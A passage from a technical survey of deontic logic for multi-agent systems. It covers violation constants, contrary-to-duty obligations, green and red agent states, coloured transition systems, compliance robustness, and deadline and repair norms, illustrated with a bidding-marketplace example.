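Leaving V out of the last row also causes a problem. The sequence "stay silent, then withhold" ends in a state without V, so it counts as permitted. Ron van der Meyden raised this objection with another example: if it is permitted to open the door after killing the president, then it is permitted to kill the president and then open the door. His own logic marks the transitions in a sequence as permitted or forbidden, not just the final state.

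### Duties that fall due at the same time or earlier

The solution depends on the award coming after the bids. But in Chisholm's story, before Jones goes or fails to go, he has to decide whether to tell his neighbours that he is coming. He has not yet violated anything at that point, so there is no state "after the violation" in which to put the duty not to tell.

Meyer accordingly distinguishes three versions of Chisholm's set. In the forward version the second action follows the first, as in the marketplace. In the parallel version the two happen together, and in the backward version the second action comes first. He reports that *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic Revisited* (Meyer and Dignum, 1994) and later work by Meyer and colleagues represented all three in dynamic logic, but only by using several violation constants.

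The parallel version shows most simply what goes wrong with one. Take the marketplace that forbids late bids and requires any late bid to carry a mark. With & for actions performed together, the two norms are:

- [late]V
- [late & ~mark]V

An unmarked late bid is still a late bid, so the second norm, which requires late bids to be marked, follows from the first, which forbids them. A drafter could delete the second norm without changing the model. An agent that is going to bid late also has no reason in the model to mark its bid, since marked and unmarked late bids both lead to V.

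The backward version fails in a similar way. Jones ought to go whether or not he has told anyone, so his first duty already includes [tell][~go]V. That formula is also the natural way to write the third norm, which forbids telling and then staying at home. The description is consistent, but one of its norms is again redundant.

### One constant for each norm

Giving each norm its own constant solves this problem. For late bids, the designer writes [late]V₁ and [late & ~mark]V₂, and neither formula implies the other. A marked late bid leads only to V₁, while an unmarked one leads to both V₁ and V₂, so marking is better even though both bids are violations. The agent also avoids the duty to bid late that it acquired in SDL, because no norm makes *not* bidding late a violation.

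Chisholm's story also comes out better. One can number the constants after the duty to go (V₁), the duty to tell if he goes (V₂) and the duty not to tell if he stays (V₃):

| What Jones does | Violations |
|---|---|
| tells, then goes | none |
| does not tell, then goes | V₂ |
| does not tell, then stays | V₁ |
| tells, then stays | V₁ and V₃ |

If Jones is going to stay at home, he does better not to tell, since he then commits only one of the two violations. This comparison is easy because one set of violations contains the other. The second and third rows are harder. Once Jones has failed to tell, he will violate something whether he goes or stays, and neither set contains the other. Most people would say that he should go and help unannounced, but that requires judging V₁ to be worse than V₂. Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, credit a 1994 paper by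 Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa with first tying the constants directly to norms, by numbering them. That paper also discussed how one might order the violations to choose the best action when every option leads to one. The designer has to supply the ordering, because the labels only identify which norms are violated.

Before Jones has gone or stayed, which is when he needs an instruction, the labelled model contains no duty to tell or to keep quiet, because neither act leads to a violation by itself. He can work out that he should keep quiet if he is going to stay. To conclude that he should keep quiet, he would need the premise that he is going to stay, which is the fourth sentence and cannot be expressed in dynamic logic. The before-and-after solution therefore gives a contrary-to-duty instruction only when the second duty comes due after the first is violated. Many rules that designers write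 have this order, since fines and repairs come after the offence.

In the marketplace, labels remove the awkward choice about the last row of the earlier table. V₁, for the broken bidding norm, can stay true after the silence. Awarding a contract then adds V₃, while withholding it adds nothing. Strictly, both actions still lead to a state with V₁ and so count as forbidden by the bidding norm. Meyer describes a remedy, also from the 1994 paper, which looks at the change that an action makes:

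- F⁻(α) = ¬V ∧ [α]V. The action causes a violation that was not there before, which is a deterioration.
- P⁺(α) = V ∧ [α]¬V. The action removes a violation, which is an improvement.

An action is deontically indifferent if it leaves the violation status unchanged. With a single V, awarding a contract after the silence would be indifferent, because a violation has already occurred. Relative to V₃, awarding the contract is a deterioration, but withholding it is not.

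Labels can also be used to identify the violator. In Meyer's logic, O(α & β) is equivalent to O(α) ∧ O(β), so with three bidders the joint duty to bid divides into three individual duties. The designer can attach a separate constant to each duty and see which agent did not bid.

A constant can still only be true or false. If reopening the bidding makes V₁ false, the model no longer records that the agent was late. If V₁ stays true, the model cannot distinguish an agent that has made up for its violation from one that has not. Mellema and Dignum add that numbered constants cannot represent several violations of the same norm, so their own violation operators have time stamps.

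### Programs that produce violation facts

In a logic, the designer states where the violations are, but a running system has to compute them from what the agents do. Two programming languages from the 2000s do this, one starting from the agent's action and the other from the resulting state.

*A Functional Program for Agents, Actions, and Deontic Specifications* (Wyner, 2006) presents the Abstract Contract Calculator, a Haskell prototype for simulating agents under contracts. In place of V, the calculator uses a record with five fields: the action done, the type of norm, the action the norm is about, the verdict ("fulfilled" or "violated"), and the agent. An obligation is a list of such records. If Jill must leave the room, one record marks leaving as fulfilment and another marks remaining as violation.

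Wyner argues that not every alternative to an obligatory action is a violation. If Bill must deliver pizzas for an hour, some of what he does in that hour has no bearing on that duty. The program therefore computes the *opposite* of an action, which has the same preconditions but reverses one of its effects. For example, remaining in the room is the opposite of leaving it. Only performing the opposite produces a violation record. If an action has no opposite, the program creates no obligation, on the principle that an agent must be able to violate any obligation it has.

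In Wyner's example, when Jill remains in the room, the program records the violation and its time in a history. That entry triggers a separate rule, which replaces her obligation to leave with an obligation to pay Bill £5. If she had left, she would have received permission to eat an ice cream. In the marketplace, a designer could use the entry for the silent bidder to trigger a prohibition on the initiator. The new duty arises because the violation is on record, and Wyner considers this the way to distinguish a contrary-to-duty obligation from a primary duty that has merely changed. The history remains unchanged when the agent's duties later change, so a repair need not erase the record of the violation.

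Detailed records make it possible to distinguish readings of a sequential duty that Meyer's law for sequences does not. Suppose a seller must pack the goods and then ship them, but only packs them. On Meyer's reading, the seller has fulfilled one duty and violated another. Wyner points out that a contract might instead impose a single duty to perform the whole sequence, which the seller has violated. The calculator can represent both readings and a third, in which the duty to ship arises only after packing but a failure to ship still counts as a violation of the whole sequence.

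*On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues, 2009) describes states using brute facts, such as an agent being on a platform without a ticket, and institutional facts, such as the agent having committed a violation. Counts-as rules derive institutional facts from brute facts, and sanction rules derive brute facts from institutional facts. In the paper's example program, being on the platform without a ticket counts as a ticket violation, which brings a fine of 25 euros. Being on the train without a ticket triggers a special constant, viol⊥, which no reachable state may contain, so the interpreter prevents the passenger from boarding. The programmer thus uses rules of almost the same form to enforce the platform norm and regiment the train norm.

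The first and third norms of the marketplace could read:

```
bidding_closed, not bid(X)          => viol_bid(X)
bidding_closed, not bid(X), awarded => viol_award(initiator)
```

The variable X identifies the silent agent, and the initiator's offence has its own label. If the platform can refuse an award, the designer can prevent the initiator from making one by replacing the right-hand side of the second rule with viol⊥. The language has no operator for duties, and Aştefănoaei and colleagues do not assume that agents can reason about the norms. To decide what to do after the silence, an initiator would have to work out which of its actions would trigger a rule.

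After each action, the interpreter checks that no regimentation rule applies to the resulting brute facts, then updates them. It next applies the counts-as rules, and finally the sanction rules. This order guarantees regimentation but not enforcement, because a sanction can itself create a violation. If a fine took a bidder's deposit below the required minimum, the interpreter would detect the violation only after the next action. If no action followed, it would never apply the second sanction. Aştefănoaei and colleagues express both properties as temporal logic formulas and check them with a model checker. They also consider a more "liberal" society, where monitoring runs as a separate process instead of after every action. In that case, the designer must also assume that the monitor eventually runs.

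The interpreter recomputes the institutional facts from the current brute facts each time. When the passenger on the platform buys a ticket, the violation disappears and only the fine remains as evidence. The brute facts form a set, so in a larger program where tickets expired, a passenger caught twice would have the same entry, fined(psg,25), as a passenger caught once.

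## Permitted and forbidden states and transitions

A violation constant is true or false of the whole system. Alessio Lomuscio and Marek Sergot instead judge each agent separately, by sorting the states it can be in into permitted and forbidden ones. This makes it possible to ask what one agent can rely on if another behaves correctly.

### Green and red local states

Their starting point is the interpreted system, a model of distributed computing that Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses introduced in 1990. Lomuscio and Sergot add norms to it and call the result a deontic interpreted system. The construction has four steps:

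1. Each agent i has a set of local states. A local state contains all the information about the system that the agent has, such as the values of its program's variables. The environment has local states too, which cover things like messages in transit.
2. A global state consists of one local state for the environment and one for each agent. The system is a set of global states, which need not include every combination.
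3. The designer divides each agent's local states into green (allowed) and red (disallowed), with at least one green state for each agent. Red can stand for a crash or for any departure from the agent's protocol.
4. O_i(φ) is true at a global state if φ is true at every global state in which agent i's local state is green.

For the marketplace, consider only finished rounds of bidding. A bidder's local state is green if it has bid and red if it has stayed silent. The initiator's local state has to include whether it received all the bids, because its duty depends on that:

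| Initiator's local state | Colour |
|---|---|
| all bids received, contract awarded | green |
| all bids received, no contract | red |
| a bid missing, contract awarded | red |
| a bid missing, no contract | green |

If p stands for "all agents bid" and q for "a contract is awarded", then O_init(p → q) and O_init(¬p → ¬q) are both true, and O_b("b bids") is true for each bidder b. This description is consistent and identifies who is in breach. It also avoids the redundancy found in SDL, because the norm to bid and the norm to withhold the contract belong to different agents. The initiator can be green even when a bidder does not bid, so the initiator's norm to withhold the contract in that case is not vacuous.

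The redundancy returns when one agent has both duties. If a bidder must not bid late, no green state of that bidder contains a late bid. Both "if the bid is late, it carries a mark" and "if the bid is late, it carries no mark" are then true in all the bidder's green states.

### The logic of correct functioning

Let g_i mean that agent i is in a green local state, and let □ mean "in every global state". Then

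O_i(φ) = □(g_i → φ).

This is Anderson's reduction with a separate constant for each agent, and with a constant for correct behaviour instead of violation. Axioms K and D of SDL both hold. So do two others, in which P_i(φ) means that φ is true in at least one global state where agent i is green:

- 4: O_i(φ) → O_i(O_i(φ))
- 5: P_i(φ) → O_i(P_i(φ))

K, D, 4 and 5 make up the logic KD45, which is the whole story if there is only one agent. When there are several, KD45 for each agent is too weak, because it has models in which moving to one of agent j's correct states changes which states count as correct for agent i. The missing axiom is

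P_i(φ) → O_j(P_i(φ)), for any agents i and j.

Lomuscio and Sergot prove that KD45 with this axiom is sound and complete for deontic interpreted systems, so its theorems are exactly the formulas true in all such systems. They read the axiom as a weak kind of consistency between agents, meaning that j's protocol cannot exclude a possibility that i's protocol leaves open. This reading perhaps overstates the axiom, because P_i(φ) is a claim about the whole model. If it is true in one state, it is true in all of them, including those where j is green. The axiom still allows two agents to have specifications that they cannot both meet.

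### The bit transmission problem

In the bit transmission problem, a sender S wants to send one bit to a receiver R and to know when R has it. The channel may lose any message in either direction. Under the usual protocol, S keeps sending the bit until it receives an acknowledgement. R does nothing until it receives the bit, then sends acknowledgements forever.

In the standard definition for interpreted systems, agent i knows φ, written K_i(φ), if φ is true in every global state where i has the same local state as it has now. An agent therefore knows everything that follows from its local state, even if it hasn't worked it out.

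Write "recbit" for "R has received the bit" and "recack" for "S has received an acknowledgement". If R follows the protocol, it acknowledges only a bit that it has received, so

recack → recbit

is true in every global state. A sender that holds an acknowledgement therefore knows that R has the bit. S also knows what it sent, so if the bit is 0, it knows that R knows this: K_S(K_R(bit = 0)). R remains less well informed, because it cannot tell whether any of its acknowledgements got through.

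Now suppose that R may send an acknowledgement before it has received anything. Lomuscio and Sergot model this by giving R extra local states and colouring them red. The table lists the possible combinations if the bit is 0, leaving out a receiver that acknowledges falsely and gets the bit later:

| Sender | Receiver | Receiver's colour |
|---|---|---|
| no acknowledgement | no bit | green |
| no acknowledgement | has the bit | green |
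| no acknowledgement | no bit, has acknowledged falsely | red |
| has an acknowledgement | has the bit | green |
| has an acknowledgement | no bit, has acknowledged falsely | red |

A sender with an acknowledgement cannot distinguish the last two rows, and in one of them R lacks the bit. So recack → recbit fails, and the sender does not know that R has the bit. O_R(recack → recbit) still holds, since the implication is true in every row where R is green. This depends on R staying red after its false acknowledgement. If R turned green again while the message was still on its way, there would be a state where R is green and the sender has an acknowledgement, but R lacks the bit.

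The sender needs more than O_R(recack → recbit), because it wants to draw a conclusion from the acknowledgement in front of it. For this Lomuscio and Sergot define knowledge on the assumption that another agent is functioning correctly:

K_i^j(φ) = K_i(g_j → φ).

After the sender receives an acknowledgement of a 0, K_S^R(K_R(bit = 0)) holds. The sender cannot distinguish between two rows, but it considers only the one where R is green, and in that row R has the bit.

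This is a weaker guarantee than knowledge because K_S^R(φ) does not imply φ. In the last row of the table, the sender "knows", assuming that R is correct, something untrue. But K_i^j(φ) is equivalent to K_i(K_i^j(φ)), so the sender can always tell whether it has this kind of knowledge and can use it in deciding what to do. The operator is useful only while the sender is unsure about the receiver. If S could tell that R was red, g_R would be false in every state that S considered possible, and K_S^R(φ) would be true for every φ.

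A less damaging fault is that R may fail to acknowledge a bit it has received but never acknowledges falsely. An acknowledgement still proves that R has the bit, so the sender can rely on any that arrives. R can also recover, since a protocol can let it return from red to green by sending the acknowledgement it owes. The first of three variations in Lomuscio and Sergot's *The bit transmission problem revisited* is an agent that fails to do something it is supposed to do.

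One can also add a third agent, a controller C, that watches the channel and blocks false acknowledgements. C cannot see R's local state, so it presumably has to judge by whether the channel has delivered the bit. With C added, O_C(recack → recbit) is true, and K_S^C(K_R(bit = 0)) holds when the sender receives an acknowledgement. Communication works again if C works correctly, however R behaves.

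The controller C does not restore the original guarantee, because the sender S still depends on an assumption about another agent. S is still better off if it has more reason to trust C than R, for example because the marketplace operator runs C and a stranger runs R. Otherwise, S gains little.

### Why the green states cannot express a later duty

In a deontic interpreted system, the set of green states is the same whichever state the system is in, so O_i(φ) is true in every state or in none. In the marketplace, if a bidder stays silent, the initiator should acquire a duty to withhold the contract. But O_init(¬q) is still false, because the initiator is also green in states where everyone bid (p) and it awarded a contract (q). The conditional O_init(¬p → ¬q) is true after the silence, but it was also true before, and O_init(¬q) does not follow from it and ¬p.

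The fixed green set also means that every agent knows every other agent's specification, because if O_j(φ) is true, it is true in all the states that agent i considers possible. Lomuscio and Sergot's *Extending interpreted systems with some deontic concepts* lists O_j(φ) → K_i(O_j(φ)) among the formulas that are not valid, but it is valid on the paper's own definitions. Real agents often do not know each other's specifications, and these models cannot represent that.

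Lomuscio and Sergot acknowledge the restriction, warning that O_i does not mean "it is obligatory for agent i that" and offering "whenever agent i is functioning correctly" instead. They mention an alternative, a function that picks out a set of green states for each local state, so that what counts as correct could change after a violation. They found it less appealing for their purposes and did not pursue it. The bit transmission problem did not require it, since the question there is what an acknowledgement proves.

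Even a changing set of green states would not specify how an agent gets from a red state to a green one. Lomuscio and Sergot's example of a receiver that recovers by sending a late acknowledgement involves a transition, but their formal language has no operators for time or action. To express a duty to recover, or to behave decently in a situation that is already bad, the designer has to classify transitions as well as states as permitted or forbidden.

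### Colouring transitions as well as states

In the 2000s, Sergot and Robert Craven used coloured transition systems, in which the designer colours each state green (permitted) or red (forbidden), and separately colours each transition the same way. Their language nC+ adds rules about colours to C+, an existing language for specifying what actions do and which facts persist afterwards. *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties* (Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues, 2023), which Craven and Sergot co-authored, separates the norms from the description of what can happen. The designer first writes an uncoloured transition system, then a list of norms. Anything that no norm colours red stays green, which gives exactly one colouring with as little red as possible.

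The two kinds of colour correspond to two kinds of norm. "No food in laboratories" is about states, since it does not matter how the food got there. "No smoking" is about actions. One constraint relates them: a green transition from a green state must lead to a green state. Equivalently,

(the start is green and the end is red) → the transition is red.

Under this constraint, an agent that turns an acceptable situation into an unacceptable one has done something wrong. The constraint does not apply to transitions that start in a red state, unlike Meyer's rule, which forbids any action that leads to violation.

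Kulicki and colleagues show why this matters with the example of a woman who has £10,000 in cash and an overdue debt of £20,000. She can buy a car or pay off half of the debt. She will still be in debt either way, so both actions lead to a red state, and Meyer's rule forbids both. It would also forbid her to pay her taxes or give flowers to a neighbour. Under the constraint, none of these acts is red merely because the debt remains. To guide her choice, the designer adds a norm that anyone with an overdue debt and some cash must pay what they can. Buying the car is then red and paying off half of the debt is green, though all three states in the example are red.

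With a single V, the designer could not count a silence followed by no contract as a violation without forbidding both of the initiator's options. Coloured transitions remove this difficulty:

| Transition | From | To | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| all bid | green | green | green |
| someone stays silent | green | red | red |
| award after all bid | green | green | green |
| no award after all bid | green | red | red |
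| award after a silence | red | red | red |
| no award after a silence | red | red | green |

The bidder's silence leaves the initiator in a bad situation. The initiator can still act correctly by withholding the contract, but it acts wrongly if it awards one. The withholding norm does not follow from the bidding norm, because the constraint does not colour transitions from red states. With several agents, the designer can colour states and transitions separately for each agent, so that the silence counts against only the bidder.

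Transition norms also allow factual detachment, the step from a conditional duty and a true condition to an actual duty. State norms do not, because, like O_i, they are true either throughout the model or not at all. Kulicki and colleagues compare two ways of keeping people from heating a room with the window open. A state norm makes "window open and heating on" red, so the constraint forbids anyone to bring it about from a green state. But if the window is already open and the heating on, the state norm does not require anyone to act. A transition norm that forbids every action resulting in that combination also applies in that case, so somebody has to shut the window or turn off the heating.

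Kulicki and colleagues define an optional rule that requires agents to leave red states when they can. If some green transition leads from a red state to a green one, every transition from that red state to another red state becomes red. They think people can reasonably challenge this rule, particularly where there are several agents, and the marketplace example supports their view. If the initiator could reopen the bidding, and the designer counted the reopened round as green, withholding the contract would be red. The initiator would then have a duty to repair the bidder's fault, which none of the three norms contains.

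Kulicki and colleagues regard the constraint itself as hard to dispute, although they make it optional too. It has an uncomfortable result when an action can have more than one outcome. In another of their examples, a builder has to finish by a deadline and work safely, but working safely may or may not get the job done in time. Under the constraint, the transition is green if the job is finished in time and red if it is not, although the builder did the same thing in both cases. That is acceptable for a contract, where a builder who misses the deadline is in breach however hard they worked. It is less useful as guidance to the builder, who can choose how to work but not which of the two transitions occurs.

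### Robustness when some agents do not comply

Colours mark what is wrong, but the designer of a marketplace also wants to know how much wrongdoing can occur before its rules stop working. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge make this question precise in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*. They use a transition system K in which exactly one agent causes each transition. A normative system η is a set of forbidden transitions that leaves at least one permitted transition out of every state. The designer has an objective φ, written in the temporal logic CTL, which can express, for example, that something will eventually happen on every path.

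When a group of agents C complies, the model loses the forbidden transitions that belong to C and keeps everyone else's. Write K[C] for what is left. Compliance therefore has the same effect on the model as regimentation, but only for the members of C. Three definitions follow:

- C is sufficient if φ is true in K[C′] for every group C′ that includes C. The objective is safe if C complies, whatever the others do.
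- C is necessary if every group C′ for which φ is true in K[C′] includes C. Without all of C, the objective fails.
- The resilience of η is the largest number k such that φ remains true whichever k agents, or fewer, do not comply.

The resilience of the three marketplace norms depends on the objective. If the objective is that every round ends with complete bidding and a contract, one silent bidder can defeat it, and so can an initiator that refuses to award. Every agent is therefore necessary, and the resilience is 0. A more modest objective is that the initiator never awards a contract on incomplete bids. The initiator's compliance is sufficient for this, but so is the compliance of all the bidders, because the bids are then never incomplete. No agent is necessary. Any one agent can misbehave without defeating the objective, but the initiator and one bidder together can defeat it, so the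 resilience is 1.

Ågotnes and colleagues give a less symmetrical example, in which four agents share a printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent *a* needs the printer and a PC, *b* the printer and a scanner, *c* a scanner and a PC, and *d* only a scanner. The norm is that an agent that holds everything it needs must release it at its next turn. The objective is that every agent repeatedly gets everything it needs. Agents *a* and *b* are both necessary, since either could keep the only printer forever. They are not sufficient, because *c* and *d* could each keep a scanner and leave *b* without one, but adding either *c* or *d* makes the group sufficient. The resilience is 0. If *a* leaves, any two of the remaining three agents are sufficient, and the resilience rises to 1.

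To check whether C is sufficient, one has in general to consider every group that includes C, and the number of these groups doubles with each agent outside C. For universal objectives, which concern what happens on every path, it is enough to check that φ is true in K[C], because further compliance only removes paths. This single check may not be enough when the objective is that something remain possible, since further compliance may remove the only path on which it happens.

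| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is C sufficient? | co-NP-complete |
| Is C sufficient, for a universal objective? | polynomial time |
| Is C necessary? | co-NP-complete |
| Is the compliance of any k agents sufficient? | co-NP-complete |
| Is there a norm for which C is sufficient? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

In a co-NP-complete problem, a counterexample is easy to check, but no fast way is known to confirm that none exists. Here a counterexample is a group whose compliance does not secure the objective. The hardness proof represents each variable of a propositional formula as an agent, and the variable is true when that agent does not comply. Each group of compliant agents then corresponds to one truth assignment, and the objective is achieved whichever agents comply exactly when the formula is a tautology. Under standard assumptions, the last problem in the table is harder still, because the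 designer has to find a norm and then check it against all the groups.

These are worst-case results. Many objectives that designers care about, such as "no contract is ever awarded on incomplete bids", are universal, and for those, deciding whether a trusted group is enough is no harder than ordinary model checking.

Some safety arguments are about any group that fits a description, rather than a fixed group or number. In an example from Ågotnes and colleagues, a system will not overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. They add an operator to CTL that quantifies over the groups that fit such a description, so that a model checker can test the whole claim.

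The analysis treats compliance as all or nothing. An agent outside the compliant group may break any of its norms at any time, so a bidder that is late once counts the same as one that never bids. Compliance is also permanent, and Ågotnes and colleagues note that their logic cannot express that one group complies for three steps and then another group complies instead. They contrast their approach with a temporal logic by French and others that counts forbidden transitions instead of agents. That logic can express that a property holds despite a single violation, but it has no agents, so it cannot express who committed the violation.

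## Deadlines, repeated violations and repair

A bidder that has not bid is in breach only once the bidding closes. The models described so far leave out this deadline by treating a round of bidding as a single step or by considering only finished rounds. A running system also has to represent the time before bidding closes, when the bidder has a duty it has neither fulfilled nor violated.

### When an omission becomes a violation

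An obligation that lasts for some time comes into force at one moment and usually ends at a deadline. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, distinguishes two kinds of obligation by what has to happen in the interval:

- An achievement obligation requires something to be true at least once. The agent violates it if the deadline arrives and the thing has not yet been true.
- A maintenance obligation requires something to be true throughout. The agent violates it at the first moment when the thing is false.

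Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, add punctual obligations, which an agent must fulfil as soon as they arise. The marketplace needs only achievement and maintenance obligations:

| Norm | Kind | In force | Violated when |
|---|---|---|---|
| bidding norm | achievement | from the announcement until bidding closes | bidding closes and the agent has not bid |
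| award norm | achievement | from the close until a deadline for awards | the deadline passes with no contract |
| withholding norm | maintenance | from the close until the round ends | the initiator awards a contract |

The original award norm has no deadline, so the initiator could never violate it. However long the bidders had waited, the initiator could still award the contract later. A breach of a maintenance obligation, by contrast, is apparent immediately, but without a deadline the agent can never finish complying.

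*Governing Governance* (2017) explains that temporal deontic logics typically express a duty with a deadline as "α before δ", where δ is the deadline. A duty to act immediately is then a duty to act before the next state. This formula doesn't specify when the agent may start. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) notes that an act of the right type can satisfy a deadline norm even if the agent did it before the norm came into force. If the marketplace records only that an agent has bid, a bid made yesterday fulfils a duty to bid today, so the designer has to record which round each bid belongs to.

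Maintenance and achievement obligations also differ in how many violations they can produce. In an example from Soldà and colleagues, people who test positive for a disease must stay in quarantine until they test negative. The logic turns this maintenance obligation into a series of punctual ones. The duty continues after the first breach, so a person who goes out for three days is in breach on each of them. For an achievement obligation, the logic generates a single punctual obligation when the agent acts or the deadline arrives, whichever comes first, so the agent can violate it at most once.

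### Conditional norms with deadlines

The owner of a marketplace may want to know what a new set of norms would do before introducing it. Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in *Reasoning about Normative Update* (2013), check this with norms that have four parts:

(cond, O(φ), d, san) for an obligation, and (cond, P(φ), d, san) for a prohibition.

P here stands for prohibition, not permission. The obligation or prohibition comes into force by factual detachment in any state where the condition cond is true. It stays in force until the agent obeys or violates it, even if cond becomes false. An obligation requires φ to become true by the deadline d, and a prohibition requires φ to stay false until d. The sanction san becomes true in the state where the agent violates the norm.

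Two of the marketplace's norms could read:

- (announced, O(b has bid), closed, san_b), for each bidder b
- (closed and not all bid, P(awarded), round over, san_init)

A formula can express exactly when an agent violates an obligation. Let X⁻¹ mean "in the previous state", and let χ S ψ ("χ since ψ") mean that ψ was true at some point and χ has been true ever since. A state violates the obligation if this formula is true there:

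d ∧ ¬φ ∧ (cond ∨ X⁻¹((¬φ ∧ ¬d) S (cond ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬d))).

In words, the deadline has arrived, φ is false, and the norm came into force either now or in an earlier state, since when neither φ nor d has been true. The paper's formula lacks X⁻¹ but needs it, because otherwise the part with "since" would require d to be false in the state where the deadline falls. An agent that bids exactly at the deadline is in time. If φ is already true when the norm comes into force, the agent has obeyed it without doing anything, which is the same problem as with yesterday's bid.

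Whether a state is a violation therefore depends on how the system got there. A closed round without a bid from b is a violation only if the initiator announced a task beforehand, and the state itself may not record the announcement. Alechina and colleagues therefore unfold the transition system into a tree of all its possible runs, so that each node has only one history. They then add sanctions to the nodes where violations occur. If a norm is regimented, its sanction is a special atom, san⊥, and they delete every run that contains it.

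The designer can now ask what the agents are able to do and at what price. The formula E^≤Z F(φ) means that some run reaches φ and incurs at most the sanctions in Z. Z is a multiset, a collection in which the same sanction can occur more than once, so being fined twice differs from being fined once. There are two main types of check:

- A liveness check asks whether something desirable is still possible. E^≤0 F(awarded) means that the agents can get as far as a contract without anybody incurring a sanction.
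- A safety check asks whether something undesirable has become expensive enough. Let Z allow any number of sanctions for bidders but none for the initiator. Then ¬E^≤Z F(awarded on incomplete bids) means that no run leads to such an award unless the initiator incurs a sanction.

If the initiator can award contracts only between the close and the end of the round, the marketplace passes both tests. A second logic in the same paper replaces "some run" with "the group C has a strategy", so a designer can check what C can achieve at a given price, whatever the other agents do.

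For one agent, these checks are PSPACE-complete, whereas model checking for the underlying logic, CTL, takes polynomial time. The hardness proof relies on norms that depend on the past. A run first assigns a truth value to each variable of a logical formula and later evaluates the formula. The norms penalise any run that uses a variable as true after assigning it false, or the reverse, so finding a run without sanctions involves keeping track of all the earlier assignments.

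Each of these norms can have only one open instance at a time, so if the initiator announces a second task before bidding on the first has closed, the designer needs a separate norm for each task. The parts cond, φ and d can mention only physical facts, not sanctions. The designer can still write the withholding norm, because its condition is visible in the bids, but can't directly express a norm that takes effect because an agent has violated another norm.

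### Several violations of one norm

Suppose a tenant pays the rent in January, misses February, pays in March and misses April. A single violation constant fails here, as it did for the late bidder. If the March payment makes it false, the model loses the record of February's violation, and if it stays true, the model doesn't register April's. A separate constant for each month would help only if the designer knew how long the lease would last. Mellema and Dignum report that a logic of deadlines from 2004 could not represent rent because its definition required that an agent who did the obligatory action was never in violation.

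The multisets of sanctions in the previous section can count two missed months, but they cannot record which of them the tenant has since made good. Mellema and Dignum therefore give each violation its own identity. They write

Viol(i, a, t_b, t_v, φ),

with most of these symbols as subscripts. Here i is the norm, a is the agent, t_b is the time from which the act or omission counted as a violation, and t_v is the time of the violation itself. The formula φ describes what the agent did or failed to do. The logic is a version of CTL* in which the future branches but the past does not, so every state has a definite history and a definite time.

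The operator has two versions because acts and omissions leave different traces. Both use E_a(φ), "agent a sees to it that φ", so that an agent is responsible only for what it brought about or failed to bring about.

An agent commits a violation by acting only if it saw to it that φ in the state just before t_v, and φ counted as a violation whenever it was true between t_b and t_v. A violation by omission occurs at a deadline, and only if the agent has not seen to it that φ since the previous deadline, or since t_b if that is later. The number of deadlines so far must also be greater than the number of times the agent has done φ plus the number of its earlier violations.

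For the tenant, with t_b at the start of the lease, the count goes as follows:

| Month | Deadlines so far | Payments so far | Earlier violations | New violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| February | 2 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| March | 3 | 2 | 1 | no |
| April | 4 | 2 | 1 | yes |

The count also allows payment in advance. A tenant who pays twice in January commits no violation in February, because two payments match two deadlines.

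Once a violation is true, it stays true in every later state. February's violation has t_v = 2 and April's has t_v = 4, so the model keeps both. A formula can test whether a violation is new by comparing t_v with the current time. Two other operators add a time of repair or a time of punishment to a violation without deleting it. They also keep a count, so a tenant behind for both February and April has to make two repairs before April's violation is treated as repaired. In the marketplace, a bidder that submits its bid after the initiator reopens the round would have a repaired violation, but its history would still differ from that of a bidder that was on time.

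### Repair as a second norm

Designers often want a fine to apply only if the offender fails to put things right. Mellema and Dignum do this by letting one norm's violation activate another norm. Their example concerns litter in a plaza:

- Norm i forbids an agent to litter from when it enters the plaza until it leaves. The remedy for a violation is to pick up the litter.
- Norm j comes into force when an agent violates norm i, and ends when the agent repairs that violation. It obliges the agent to pick up the litter before leaving the plaza, on pain of a fine.

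A short run shows how the norms interact:

| Time | What happens | Violations and duties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the agent enters the plaza | norm i now forbids littering |
| 1 | it throws a can | |
| 2 | the can is on the ground | violation of i by acting, with t_b = 0 and t_v = 2; norm j now requires the agent to pick the can up |
| 3 | it walks on | the duty under j is open but not violated |
| 4 | it leaves without the can | violation of j by omission, with t_b = 2 and t_v = 4; the agent must pay the fine |

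If the agent picks up the can at time 3 instead, norm j ends and no fine is due. The model still contains the violation at time 2, now with a repair. If the agent throws another can later, the new violation has a different t_v and activates norm j again.

The time stamps are useful here because they distinguish separate offences. Soldà and colleagues also have a norm triggered by a violation, in which breaking quarantine creates a duty to pay a fine by the end of the month. But their logic represents this duty by a single atom without a time stamp, so a person who breaks quarantine for ten days before paying anything owes only one fine, which may or may not be what the legislator wanted.

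The second norm can also apply to a different agent. In another of Mellema and Dignum's examples, agent b must call out agent a for littering, and agent c must call out b for failing to do so. Such "meta-norms" could require an endless series of further norms, each covering failures to enforce the previous one. Mellema and Dignum suggest avoiding this by letting the violation of a norm activate that same norm again.

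The definitions are awkward in two ways. An obligation to do φ before δ exists only if δ eventually occurs on every possible path. In the plaza, δ is the agent's departure, so if the agent can stay forever, norm j creates no duty to pick anything up. A fixed time limit would avoid this, and Mellema and Dignum's informal description of the example includes one. An agent also cannot have obligations under the same norm for two different deadlines at once, so the tenant has no obligation to pay June's rent until May's rent is paid or its deadline has passed.

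An institution that measures violations by the number of true violation formulas may count one offence twice. Throwing a can implies littering, so a single throw makes the agent guilty of both throwing a can and littering, under the same norm and at the same time. The institution could count the time stamps instead.

Mellema and Dignum consider their method of marking acts as violations preliminary, partly because it uses the material conditional where they would prefer some notion of causation. They have not established whether the logic is decidable. Their definitions are therefore a better guide to what a record of violations should contain than to how to compute it.

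### The privacy act

The logics in this section add something to temporal logic: sanctions in one case, violation operators in another. Many designers have tried to do without such additions and to write norms directly in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes a single run. In LTL, G(φ) means that φ is true from now on, and F(φ) means that φ is true now or at some later time. The attraction is that efficient model checkers for LTL already exist. Governatori objects that LTL may be unsuitable for norms, and supports this with an invented privacy act that resembles Australian law:

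1. Collecting personal information is forbidden unless a court order authorises it.
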